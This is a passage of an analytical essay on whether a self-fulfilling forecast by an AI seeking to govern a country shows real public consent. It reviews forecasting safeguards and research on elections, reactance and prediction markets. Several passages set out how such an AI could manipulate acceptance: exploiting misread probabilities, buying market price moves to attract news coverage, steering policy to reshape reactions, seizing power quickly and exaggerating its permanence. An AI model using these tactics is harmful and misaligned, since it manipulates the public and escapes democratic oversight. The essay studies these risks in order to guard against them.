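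Hudson's theorems also assume that all the forecasters have the same information and care only about their scores. If they were all copies of the AI that hoped to govern, they might care more about getting into office than about outscoring one another.

### Forecasting without a stake in the result

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to train a forecaster that never acquires an incentive to influence events. Their design, Scientist AI, builds on a 2025 proposal by Bengio and others. Its Predictor estimates the probabilities that follow from a fixed body of evidence, and a separate program, the Scaffold, selects which estimates to release.

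The Predictor's training must not reward it for what happens after someone uses a forecast. The same rule applies to choosing among versions of the model, so the government could not keep whichever version has the best record after deployment. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own forecasts. It treats publishing a number as an outside action and estimates what would follow. For the ruling AI's country, it could estimate that 29.8 percent of people would accept the AI's authority after a forecast of 35 percent, and 90 percent after a forecast of 90 percent, without favoring either forecast.

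Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of this indifference, called consequence-invariance. Imagine a marker that moves one step left or right at a time, and suppose that any forecast from 25 to 75 percent for a step to the right becomes the actual probability of that step. A forecaster could steer the marker to a point ten steps to the right of zero by forecasting 75 percent when the marker is left of that point and 25 percent when it is right of it. Consequence-invariance rules this out because any pull towards a point on one side of zero must be matched by an equal pull towards the corresponding point on the other side, but it doesn't rule out steering the marker to zero itself.

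This protection depends on the symmetry between left and right, so it applies only between futures that are interchangeable given the forecaster's starting assumptions and knowledge of the past. Accepting an AI government and refusing one are not interchangeable, because the evidence about hospitals, elections and past revolts bears on them differently. When the forecast is about acceptance, most of the protection would have to come from the ban on rewarding consequences.

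That ban may not be enough, because, as Hudson points out, a model trained only on historical data could still start to steer outcomes once its forecasts can affect them. Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous Predictor would need to make many coordinated errors, that such errors would be rare among possible Predictors, and that training would not favor them. They proved that, at any level of training error, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most the share of Predictors at that level that are dangerous, multiplied by how much training can increase that share. They argue that both numbers are probably small, but nobody has measured either for a real system.

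Even a Predictor that works perfectly leaves the Scaffold to choose between 10, 60 and 90 percent. Bengio and colleagues want the Scaffold to choose by explicit criteria that outsiders can audit, and one of their suggestions is to prefer the safer forecast. That preference could favour the ruling AI, because there may be riots and strikes if nine million people refuse its rule, and calm if nine million accept it. A Scaffold that minimised predicted harm over the next year could publish 90 percent every time. An auditor could confirm that it had followed the rule, but following the rule would have given the AI its majority. The Scaffold can also withhold the forecast if the predicted harm is too high, but that may also be riskier than publishing 90 percent.

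### Answering with a range

Heitzig proposes removing this choice. He accepts that forecasts influence people, since people ask for them in order to act on them, but he worries that a forecaster with several correct answers must pick one, and that a capable system could learn to use that freedom. So he has it report a set of values by a fixed rule. It must report the smallest set that contains whatever happens if people adopt any part of the set as the answer.

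If the answer has to be an unbroken range, the rule works like this for the AI's country:

1. If the AI gives no answer, 35 percent accept. The range must therefore include 35.
2. If people take 35 percent as the answer, and then take each result as the next answer, acceptance falls towards 10 percent but never below it. The range must therefore extend down to 10.
3. The range from 10 to 35 percent contains the result of every forecast within it, so it needs no further values.

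The AI would therefore report "10 to 35 percent". Heitzig proved that, under three assumptions, the answer always runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. The curve must have no jumps, acceptance must never fall when the forecast rises, and a range must not provoke a reaction outside those to the single values in it. The 10/60/90 curve has no jumps, and it falls only for forecasts below about 0.7 percent, which this calculation never reaches.

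The third assumption is less certain. People who hear "10 to 35 percent" may decide that the AI doesn't understand the country, and acceptance might then fall to 5 percent, which is outside the range. Heitzig's main example, in which a company's founder finds vague forecasts unsettling, breaks this assumption. Without the requirement of an unbroken range, the smallest set in that example consists of one unbroken range and some scattered points.

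The range also leaves out 60 and 90 percent, although either would be correct if published. Heitzig's defense is that someone who starts from the baseline and keeps correcting her forecast would never reach them. But he also offers a version that must include the baseline and every fixed point, which gives 10 to 90 percent for this country. He calls the choice between the two versions "a real modelling decision", so the designer keeps some discretion. The first version also depends heavily on the baseline. A baseline of 59 percent would give a range of 10 to 59, while 61 would give 61 to 90.

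A range would still have restrained the AI more than a single number did. Its forecast of 80 percent lies outside the first range and is only one of many possibilities in the second. If the law let the AI take office only when the whole range was above one half, neither range would have allowed it. Heitzig suggests a similar safety check, in which a system would act only if even the highest plausible estimate of harm was acceptable.

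### When the forecaster also governs

Each of these remedies needs someone other than the forecaster to make a decision. With hidden forecasts, someone who has not read them has to decide whether the AI takes office. Competing forecasters need a separate decision-maker to advise. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantee covers the Predictor but not agents that others build on top of it, and a government is such an agent. If the ruling AI fills all these roles, it can ignore an inconvenient answer or ask a different question.

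The remedies also take the reaction curve as given, but a government can change it, and honest forecasting cannot solve that problem. Suppose the AI improves the clinics and, whatever the forecast, this wins over one in ten of the people who would otherwise have refused. The baseline rises only from 35 to 41.5 percent, but the fixed points at 10 and 60 percent disappear, leaving about 92 percent as the only correct forecast.

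After that, only one fixed point is available to the Scaffold, and Heitzig's range runs from 41.5 to about 92 percent whichever version the AI uses. Training that does not account for consequences would also lead to 92 percent. Of the remedies, only the question about hidden forecasts would still reveal that most people would not have accepted the AI without a forecast. The AI could follow every rule about forecasts and still get the result it wanted by choosing policies for their effect on the curve.

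Better clinics are a good reason to accept a government, and elected governments also hope that spending will win people over. An outside body could make it harder for the AI to choose policies for the sake of the forecast. It could require the AI to publish its budget first, have independent forecasters estimate the curve under that budget, and hold the AI to the budget afterwards. The body would have to impose these requirements before the AI took office, while it could still refuse to let the AI govern.

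## How people respond to forecasts of their own acceptance

The 10/60/90 curve is invented. Nobody has measured how a forecast that people will accept an AI government affects how many of them do. But researchers have tested parts of that situation. They have shown election forecasts to voters and false popularity rankings to music listeners, announced restrictions that were either certain or only likely, and told people that an AI had already predicted their choices.

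### Election forecasts and turnout

A forecast has a bandwagon effect if it draws people towards the side expected to win, and an underdog effect if it draws them towards the side expected to lose. *Are They Willing to Participate?* (2025), a review of research on turnout, cites several laboratory studies that found bandwagon effects. A one-sided forecast can also keep both sides' supporters at home, because a single vote seems unlikely to matter.

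Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, used a voting game with 1,171 people to test how forecasts affect voting. In each of five rounds, a player belonged to one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for it. She gained $2 if her team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, she saw her team's expected share of the vote and its chance of winning, both of which the researchers had picked at random. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the chance of winning was 20 points away from even odds, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. Whether the player's team was ahead or behind had no detectable effect on voting, nor did the expected share of the vote, which varied only between 40 and 60 percent.

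In an election, both sides need people to vote. The ruling AI only needs people to go along with it, while its opponents have to strike, protest or withhold their taxes. A forecast that makes effort seem pointless would therefore help the AI, even if it discouraged everyone equally.

Westwood and colleagues also found that people interpret a candidate's chance of winning very differently from an expected share of the vote. They described an imaginary Senate race to 4,151 people. On the researchers' assumptions, a candidate who could expect 55 percent of the vote had an 87 percent chance of winning, so the two figures described the same race. People who saw only the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5 percent of the vote on average, while those who saw only the chance of winning expected 64.6 percent.

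An AI could exploit this gap without publishing anything false. Suppose the 10/60/90 curve describes how people react to what they think the forecast means. If the AI forecasts that 55 percent will accept its rule and people expect 56.5 percent, then 55.7 percent accept. If it forecasts an 87 percent chance that a majority will accept, and people take this to mean that 64.6 percent will, then 65.6 percent accept. Both forecasts turn out about right. But 55.7 percent is below the unstable fixed point at 60 percent and 65.6 percent is above it, so if people keep reacting to monthly surveys, acceptance falls to near 10 percent in the first case and rises to near 90 percent in the second.

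Researchers disagree about whether probability forecasts reduce turnout in real elections. In the Senate experiment, about 93 percent of people said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen also found no significant effect on voting intentions. In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman objected that their comparison of 198 people was too noisy to settle the question. Urminsky replied that the effect was still not significant when he and Shen pooled four studies with 854 people (p = .13). Messing and his co-authors think that surveys can't detect the effect, because saying that you will vote takes no effort. Gelman was undecided. He generally doubts that small interventions have large effects on behaviour, but a small effect could change the result of a close election.

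The forecaster Nate Silver complained instead that the experiment showed people to be underconfident. The paper supports this, though Gelman couldn't find where. People who were shown an 87 percent chance of a candidate winning put the chance at only 70 percent. Their estimates of the margin, however, were too extreme.

Field studies have mostly found that information about an election's closeness has only a small effect on turnout. *When Predictions Become News*, an essay on prediction markets, describes an experiment by Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler before the rerun of a tied race for the Massachusetts legislature. They told randomly chosen voters that the first election had come down to a single vote, and turnout barely changed. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) showed people different polls before the 2010 elections for US state governors. According to the essay,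 this changed people's beliefs about how close the race was but hardly affected whether they voted. In Swiss referendums, well-publicised close polls raised turnout by a few points. The essay's author earns consulting fees from an investor in Kalshi, a prediction market, which gives them a reason to conclude that forecasts do little harm, but other people ran the studies.

The largest effect comes from a study of French overseas territories, which Westwood and colleagues cite. Turnout there was 12 points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. Voters learn much more from an exit poll than from a forecast, because most of the country has already voted.

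### Beliefs about other people

In 2008 Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts published an experiment on a website where visitors could listen to unfamiliar songs and download them. They inverted the popularity ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. The false ranking became partly true for many songs, because visitors chose what they thought others had chosen. But the songs people had originally liked best gradually recovered.

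They could recover because listeners could play a song and decide whether they liked it. A citizen can judge her local clinic under the AI in the same way, and a forecast won't persuade her that the clinic has a doctor when it doesn't. But she can't try the government the country would otherwise have had. False beliefs about other people's acceptance may therefore take longer to correct than false beliefs about songs.

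In 2017, Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck reported that the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage had changed people's beliefs about what other Americans supported more than it had changed their own attitudes. If a ruling AI's forecast works the same way, people will overestimate how many others have accepted its rule before they come to find it tolerable themselves. That might be enough to change the behaviour of someone like the nurse, who goes along once she expects 55 percent of others to, but she would be acquiescing to the AI's rule rather than accepting it.

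Prediction markets now continuously supply the public with beliefs of this kind. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and readers treat the price as the event's probability. *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters* (Lee, 2026) reports a survey in which market odds changed voters' views of which candidates were electable. Electability depends on how other people will vote, so this result fits with the finding about the court ruling. Fortune (2026) reports that some election officials fear long odds will also keep voters at home, though their fear does not establish that this happens.

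*Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (Democracy Docket, 2026) reports another survey, in which more than a third of the likely voters surveyed said they would trust an election less if the market odds had favored a different result. Suppose the AI forecasts 80 percent acceptance and then allows a referendum, in which 60 percent vote against its rule. Some people might conclude that something was wrong with the referendum, so the forecast could weaken the vote's authority even if it didn't change any votes.

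People might trust a market more than the AI's own forecast, so the AI might have reason to move a market's price toward its forecast. *When Predictions Become News* gives a precedent, an email from the 1999 state election in Berlin in which a small party urged its members to buy its contracts because many citizens mistook the market price for a poll. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, matched 173.7 million trades with news coverage from 2024 and 2025. After a burst of one-sided trading moved a price by at least five points, news articles quoted that market about 33 percent more often than usual, though the same news may have caused both the trading and the coverage. They estimate that a five-point move that gets quoted corresponds to between $0.7 million and $1 million of trading. They don't claim that anyone could buy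 coverage for that amount, but a government could easily afford to try.

Rival forecasts are also less independent than they look. On election night in 2018, a flaw in the website FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50 percent. If the AI's published forecast similarly influenced independent forecasters in its country, their agreement with it would be weaker evidence that the forecast was accurate.

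*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that donors, officials and journalists react to such numbers much more than ordinary voters do. Someone who thinks an outcome is inevitable stops asking which outcome she prefers and starts asking how to position herself for it. The paper reports no experiment and leaves the size of the effect open. If it is right about who reacts most, an AI attempting a takeover might not need its forecast to change millions of people's minds. It might be enough if judges, police chiefs and senior civil servants each expected the others to give way.

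### When the outcome seems settled

Psychologists have documented two opposite responses to a rule that people didn't choose. In reactance, people resent losing a freedom, value it more than before and try to get it back. In rationalisation, they view the rule more favourably and decide that the freedom didn't matter much. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the response depends on whether the rule seems certain.

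In their first experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, the second viewed lower limits more favourably and the third less favourably. The standardised effects were 0.26 and −0.18, though the second narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). Among people who drove often, the effects were 0.41 and −0.40. People who rarely drove showed neither response.

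People might have reasoned that a law nobody was going to vote down must be a good one. The second experiment was designed to rule this out. In it, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. The Indian ban offered the same clues about whether such a law was sensible, but it didn't restrict the readers. When the ban was certain to take effect, people who read about it in their own country cared less about being able to use a phone while driving than people who read about it in India. When the ban was only likely, they cared more. This second reaction was about as strong when there was a small chance that officials would reject the ban as when there was a reasonable chance, so any real doubt seemed to be enough to produce it.

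These experiments were small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second. Their results also don't fully agree with earlier work. Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost reported in 2002 that people found an election outcome more desirable when it seemed more likely, even while it was still uncertain. Perhaps people respond differently to a likely election winner than to a likely restriction on themselves. A forecast that the public will accept an AI's rule resembles both, so it is hard to know which result applies.

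Attention may matter as well as certainty. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found reactance only when they got people to focus fully on how a policy restricted them (*Response to restrictive policies*). People who were distracted, or who weren't prompted to think about the restriction, responded favourably. By this account, a heavily publicised forecast could provoke resistance that a quiet takeover of one ministry after another would avoid.

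Laurin's 2018 paper covered three real changes: a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the inauguration of Donald Trump. People's attitudes became more favourable once each change took effect, though they had known for some time that it was coming. These findings are better evidence about government than responses to an imaginary speed limit. The inauguration is the closest of the three to an AI taking office, though Trump had won an election and his term would end after four years.

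Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, discuss an explanation for this pattern, which is that people try hardest to regain a freedom when this is difficult but possible. If it is very easy, they need little effort, and if it is impossible, they give up. Reactance should then be strongest just before a restriction takes effect and weaker afterwards. They cite the 2012 experiments for this, so their article doesn't provide separate evidence. In their own theory, which is about goals, a forbidden act becomes attractive because it serves a person's need for autonomy, and it loses some of its appeal if she has another way to meet that need. In one set of experiments, people who craved excitement became less willing to support political violence when researchers offered them a peaceful but exciting way to pursue the same cause.

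### When an AI has predicted the choice

A forecast that 80 percent of adults will accept the AI doesn't predict what any particular person will do, but an AI with her medical and tax records could make a forecast about her alone. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,305 people, on how people behave when they think an AI has predicted their individual choices. The experiments used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory.

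Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. A person can take both boxes or only Box B. An AI has supposedly already predicted her choice, and it put $3 in Box B only if it predicted that she would take Box B alone. She doesn't know what it predicted, and nothing she does now can change what is in Box B, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking Box B alone.

In the first experiment, 26 percent of people took only Box B, giving up a sure dollar, when they thought a random wheel had filled it, compared with 41 percent when they thought an AI had. In the second, 15 percent did so with a random device and 42 to 45 percent with an AI. A short chat with the AI beforehand made no significant difference. Across the two experiments, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70) when people thought an AI had filled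 the box, although no AI had actually predicted anything.

A person might give up the dollar because she treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If she takes only Box B, she reasons, the AI probably foresaw this and filled it. If she thinks the AI's prediction is right with probability *a*, she can expect *3a* dollars from taking Box B alone and *1 + 3(1 − a)* from taking both, so this reasoning favors giving up the dollar only if *a* is above two-thirds. In the second experiment, people guessed on average that the AI would be right about 62 percent of the time, and those who gave up the dollar had much the same beliefs as those who didn't. So even on this reasoning, the average person's belief didn't justify giving up the dollar. Some people may simply have been deferring to the AI.

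Naito and Shirado also tried stories closer to everyday life. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, and it chose to do so only if it predicted that you wouldn't interview elsewhere. Another company now invites you to an interview. Across three such stories, people gave something up, such as the interview, in 10.6 percent of cases without a prediction, 26.7 percent when an AI had made one, and 36.6 percent when a human expert had, so the effect isn't specific to AI.

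In these experiments, the prediction stayed hidden until people had chosen, whereas the ruling AI publishes its national forecast. The results therefore apply more to secret forecasts of individuals. Suppose people learn that the AI has already fixed next year's hospital waiting list and has given better places to those it predicted would accept its rule. The places can no longer change. The results suggest that some people might still stop criticising the AI, as if their behaviour now could affect the place they had already been given.

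The fourth experiment ran for five rounds, and people saw the AI's prediction after each one. For half of the 201 participants, it always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the other half, it always predicted that they would take both. The predictions never changed, but their overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy and warn that an observer might give the AI credit for the improvement.

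The warning is fair, but people's deference probably isn't why the prediction came true. The improvement came from the group that the AI predicted would take both boxes. Box B was always empty for that group, so anyone who took it alone got nothing, and people gradually learned to take the dollar. The prediction came true because the AI acted on it by leaving the box empty. Deference worked against the prediction, since 30.6 percent of this group still took only Box B in the last round, twice the rate with a random device in the second experiment.

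*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises doubts about an older experiment of this type, published by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. The participants seem to have believed this without good grounds, and they may not have thought hard because so little was at stake. The same doubts apply to an experiment with $3 in a box. The paper also points out that announcing a forecaster's accuracy can make the claim false. If people hear that a predictor is right 70 percent of the time, they might behave in a way that limits its accuracy to 65 percent. If they hear 65, the limit might fall to 60, and so on until the only claim that holds up is 50 percent, the same as chance.

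Experiments on conformity help to separate going along with an AI from agreeing with it. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people answered moral dilemmas after getting answers from other people, from an AI, or from an AI that gave its reasons. The index of conformity measures the average distance from the suggested answer, so a lower number means more conformity. People in the human group gave their answers aloud and also filled in a form of their own:

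| Source of the suggested answers | Average distance from them | Spoken answers that differed sharply from the written ones |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 1.12 | 56.15% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

When people agreed with other people, much of the agreement was only for show. They conformed about as much to an AI that gave reasons, but they hardly ever wrote down something different from what they had said, perhaps because the reasons convinced them. They conformed less to an AI that gave no reasons, perhaps because they felt free to disagree with a machine out loud. They would probably feel less free if the machine controlled their hospital, so this experiment doesn't show that public acceptance of a ruling AI must be sincere.

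### How large the effects are

Self-fulfilling effects are often modest. In 2005 Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed decades of research on whether teachers' expectations change how well their pupils do. They concluded that such effects are real but usually small, and that teachers' expectations predict pupils' results mainly because they are accurate.

*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) studied 6,150 prediction markets in which 1,660 people had asked about their own futures, such as whether they would reach a goal. These people could see the crowd's forecast and trade on it. The predicted outcomes happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, whereas markets on outside events were close to accurate. An optimistic public forecast was evidently not enough to bring about the outcome. It may still have helped, because nobody knows how many of these people would have succeeded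 without a market. The crowd was also slow to correct its optimism. The person concerned supplied 38 percent of the trading that moved the price towards the eventual outcome, compared with 9 percent for the creators of markets on outside events.

The effect in the voting game was modest. Voting changed by about 0.17 points for each point that the chance of winning moved away from even odds. Suppose that acceptance of the ruling AI responded to a forecast at the same rate, and that without a forecast, people would guess that 40 percent of others will accept the AI, when 35 percent actually would. A forecast of 80 percent, 40 points above that guess, would then raise acceptance by 6.8 points, to about 42 percent. That is 680,000 more people, but the AI would still be well short of a majority. The only forecast that would be correct once published is about 34 percent.

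This borrows a number from a different kind of behaviour, so it is not an estimate, but it shows how steep the 10/60/90 curve has to be. For several forecasts to be correct, acceptance must rise somewhere along the curve by more than one point for each point added to the forecast, about six times as much as voting moved in the game. That could happen where many people have similar thresholds, and an average over a wide range could hide it. Still, the election experiments give little reason to think a published number alone could take a country from 35 percent acceptance to 80.

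Acting on a forecast could change people's acceptance much more than announcing it. The exit polls had a larger effect than ordinary forecasts because the election was nearly over, and the AI's predictions in the box experiment became more accurate because it controlled the money. If acceptance of a ruling AI rose from 35 to 80 percent, the AI's takeover would be more likely to be the cause than the announcement of its forecast.

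### Before and after taking office

The same forecast may provoke refusal before the AI takes office and help produce acceptance afterwards. While Parliament can still refuse, a forecast that 80 percent of people will accept the AI describes a likely but uncertain loss of freedom, the condition under which Laurin and colleagues found reactance in their 2012 experiments. Once the AI is in office and nobody sees a way to remove it, the same forecast describes a settled fact, and the country has a different reaction curve.

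An AI that understood this would have reason to take power as soon as possible after announcing its forecast. It would have reason to exaggerate how settled the outcome was, since Laurin and colleagues think a rule's apparent permanence may matter much more than its real permanence. It might also offer its critics harmless ways to assert themselves, such as letting each town choose its own school holidays.

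This also makes it hard to compare governments by how many people accept them. Suppose one country can vote to dismiss its AI every year and another can't dismiss its AI at all. If people resist what they might still change and accept what they can't, the second AI could be more widely accepted even if it governs worse. Under the theory that Schumpe and Leander discuss, people should also show little reactance if they can leave an AI's authority whenever they like, so a lack of resistance might mean either that people are free to leave or that they have no way out.

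It is uncertain how far these findings carry over from speed limits to being governed. Laurin and colleagues doubt that people would rationalise every restriction, however certain, and give the example of the American government announcing that the state will arrange all marriages. Many people might see rule by an AI as a similar kind of restriction. The students in the experiment also had no recorded objection to the government that set the speed limit. They were judging a rule made in the usual way, whereas an AI takeover would change who makes the rules. However, a government affects people's lives far more than a speed limit does, and in the experiment the people most affected responded most strongly in both directions.

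Acceptance that depends on a regime's apparent permanence could also disappear quickly. During the 2011 uprisings in the Middle East, Laurin and colleagues speculated that citizens rationalise what a regime does as long as it feels permanent, but may turn against it once they learn that people elsewhere have overthrown a similar one. Their experiments didn't test this. If they are right, a ruling AI that 80 percent of adults had accepted for years could lose much of that acceptance within a week of a neighbouring country switching off its own AI.

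## Whether a correct forecast shows that consent was already there

According to line 3 of the AI's argument, a forecast that comes true reveals a fact about the people it describes. The survey measured acceptance, so that fact would have to be that people were willing to accept the AI's rule before they heard the forecast. Whether the survey supports this depends on how likely the same result would have been if they had not been willing beforehand.

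### What success is worth as evidence

Let *H* be the hypothesis that most people would have accepted the AI's rule without a forecast, and let *O* be the observation that most people accept it a year later. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

*likelihood ratio = Pr(O | H) / Pr(O | not H)*

The observation is evidence for the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1 and against it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation is not evidence either way. To update a belief, an observer multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by the ratio.

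Suppose an observer initially gives H a probability of 30 percent, or odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that the forecast influences nobody, and that acceptance follows with a probability of 90 percent if H is true and 10 percent if it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is 9, so a survey that finds acceptance raises the odds of H to 27 to 7, or a probability of 79 percent.

The published forecast might instead make acceptance very likely in either case, with a probability of 0.95 if H is true and 0.90 if it is false. The ratio is then about 1.06, and the same survey result raises the probability of H only from 30 to 31 percent. It would take about 41 independent successes of this kind to match one success by a forecast that influenced nobody, but an AI taking over one country gets only one such test.

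The observer would have learned more if most people had refused to accept the AI despite the forecast, because the probability of H would then have fallen from 30 to 18 percent.

Kopec gives the limiting case, a bank run like Merton's but started by an economist who uses a worthless theory to predict the bank's collapse and publishes the prediction. Her forecast is strongly self-fulfilling, meaning that once people have heard it, the collapse is certain whether or not her theory is true. The probability of collapse is therefore 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the collapse is no evidence for the theory.

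### Three voters

Forecasts with weaker effects are harder to interpret. To show this, Kopec imagines an election in which A, B and C choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst's hypothesis is that A will vote for X, and on that basis she predicts that X will win. If she keeps the prediction to herself, all three voters toss coins. If she announces it over a loudspeaker, they might react in any of three ways:

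| What the voters do | Chance that X wins if A votes for X | Chance that X wins if A votes for Y | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear nothing, and all toss coins | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| B votes for X, and the others toss coins | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| A tosses first, and B and C vote for X only if A doesn't | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| A tosses first, and B and C vote for X if A does | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

In the last two rows, B and C toss coins if they have no reason to join in. All three reactions make X more likely to win, so the prediction is weakly self-fulfilling. But X's victory is weaker evidence for the analyst's hypothesis after the first reaction, evidence against it after the second, and stronger evidence for it after the third. So knowing that a forecast helped make itself come true is not enough to tell how far to discount its success.

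Each reaction has a political counterpart. If a forecast wins over some doubters whether or not the country was already willing, acceptance becomes weaker evidence of prior consent, as in the numbers above. The reversal could happen if the AI polled people privately and spent heavily on clinics only when it found that most would refuse. Suppose an unwilling country that got the money had a 95 percent chance of accepting, and a willing country that got none had a 90 percent chance. Widespread acceptance would then be slight evidence that people had been unwilling.

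The last row favours the AI's case. People may believe a forecast of 80 percent only if it fits what they hear from their neighbours. In a willing country, the forecast would persuade remaining doubters and raise the chance of acceptance from 0.9 to 0.99. In an unwilling country, people would dismiss it and the chance would stay at 0.1. The survey would then raise the probability of H to 81 percent, slightly more than if the forecast had influenced nobody. So an AI could defend line 3 by showing that its forecast persuades people only where it is already nearly true, but it would need evidence other than the survey to show this.

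### Correcting for the forecast's influence

Cejka (2022), in *Reflexivity of Predictions as a Statistical Bias*, agrees that a forecast can change what an observation is evidence for, but he considers this a technical problem, another kind of statistical bias that standard econometric methods can in principle remove. The AI could likewise offer to estimate how much its forecast increased acceptance of its authority and subtract that amount.

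Sometimes this would work. In the voting game that Westwood and colleagues ran, a forecast 40 points away from even odds changed voting by 6.9 points. If someone knew that the AI's forecast had raised acceptance by about as much, they could conclude that about 73 percent of people, still a majority, would have accepted the AI without it. Kopec would not object, since he also wants researchers to build the effects of forecasts into their models.

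But a correction can't restore evidence that the forecast has destroyed. In the example with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, an observer who ignores the forecast's influence will think H is 79 percent likely. Correcting this mistake lowers the figure to 31 percent. The observer would need new evidence to get back to 79 percent.

The correction also requires knowing either the baseline or the reaction function, and the survey alone supplies neither.

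More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose the AI forecasts acceptance in each district with a fixed formula based on the quality of its clinics, and every forecast comes true. Perhaps good clinics win people over and the forecasts do nothing. Or perhaps the clinics do nothing and people fall in with whatever the AI forecasts. Districts with equally good clinics always get the same forecast, so the records fit both explanations, and any mixture of them. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved that this is a general problem with records made under a single fixed formula, even if they include every forecast. They also found three situations in which the records can separate the two effects:

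- The forecasts are partly random. If two districts with equally good clinics get forecasts of 70 and 75 percent by chance, a consistent difference in acceptance between such pairs must come from the forecasts.
- The formula is more complicated than the real relation between clinics and acceptance. Its forecasts then have ups and downs that the clinics can't explain, and if acceptance has the same ups and downs, the forecasts are causing them.
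- The forecasts come in steps, such as "high" and "low". Districts just above and just below the cut-off have nearly identical clinics but different forecasts.

All three require that somebody records the forecasts, that each forecast affects only its own district, and that the forecasts don't change the clinics. A ruling AI that moves money between clinics in response to its forecasts violates the last condition. A single national forecast gives no variation to work with.

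Michelson thinks that social scientists reach for statistical corrections too quickly and first need a theory of how their measuring instrument affects people. In the AI's case, that would mean a theory of how people react to a forecaster that also runs their hospitals. Northcott (2022), in *Reflexivity and fragility*, argues that influence on the subject matters less than whether causes work reliably or only now and then. If people always reacted to forecasts in the same way, researchers could learn the reaction once and correct for it everywhere. That is a fair point, but such regularity is unlikely across a change of government. People's reactions before the AI takes office may be a poor guide to their reactions afterwards.

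### How doctors recovered a baseline

A prediction that a patient will do badly can lead doctors to withdraw treatment. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Once doctors withdraw life support, the patient dies whether the prognosis was right or wrong, so the death has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the prognosis was right, even when it was. If doctors wrongly predict that a patient will recover, they continue treatment and discover the mistake.

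The mistakes can also spread to new tests. Researchers may keep a new test's results from the doctors, so that the results can't influence treatment, and then compare them with the patients' outcomes. But if doctors withdrew treatment because of an older test, the new test will look accurate whenever it repeats the older test's mistakes.

Continuing treatment would show who recovers, but it would be wrong to keep treating a patient just to check a test. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, instead studied 101 patients in German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors had not withdrawn life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered well. Doctors had tested the reflexes of some of these 33 in the first week, and 17 percent of those tested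 had lacked certain reflexes, which is supposed to be a bad sign. But none of the 16 patients who had two or more bad signs in the second week's assessment recovered well.

Sixteen patients are too few to prove much. If 10 percent of such patients recovered, a group of 16 would have no recoveries nearly one time in five. Goetze and colleagues cite two other studies, from South Korea and Italy, that also found no false alarms when two bad signs appeared together. They also report that the patients they excluded because care was withdrawn early had signs at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly under continued care. So many of the prognoses that led to withdrawal were probably right, even though acting on them made them come true.

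Where nobody can observe a baseline, experts can try to estimate it. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, 38 experts reviewed the records of 1,431 patients who had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. The experts thought 913 of the patients (64 percent) had had some chance of recovery, but nobody can check their estimates. This finding doesn't contradict the German study, since the chance may often have been small.

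The AI's country is closer to this second study, because there is no matching country where the AI held back. But unlike the doctors, the AI could have let an independent pollster ask people, before it published anything, whether they would accept its rule. People don't always know how they would react to a new government, but their answers would have been better evidence of the baseline than any survey taken afterwards.

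### A disposition to accept

The AI's best defence is to concede that people might have answered differently a year earlier. It could still argue that the forecast identified a disposition they already had, just as a sugar lump is soluble before anyone puts it in tea. On this argument, millions of adults were already disposed to accept the AI's rule once they learned that most others would, and the forecast only triggered that disposition.

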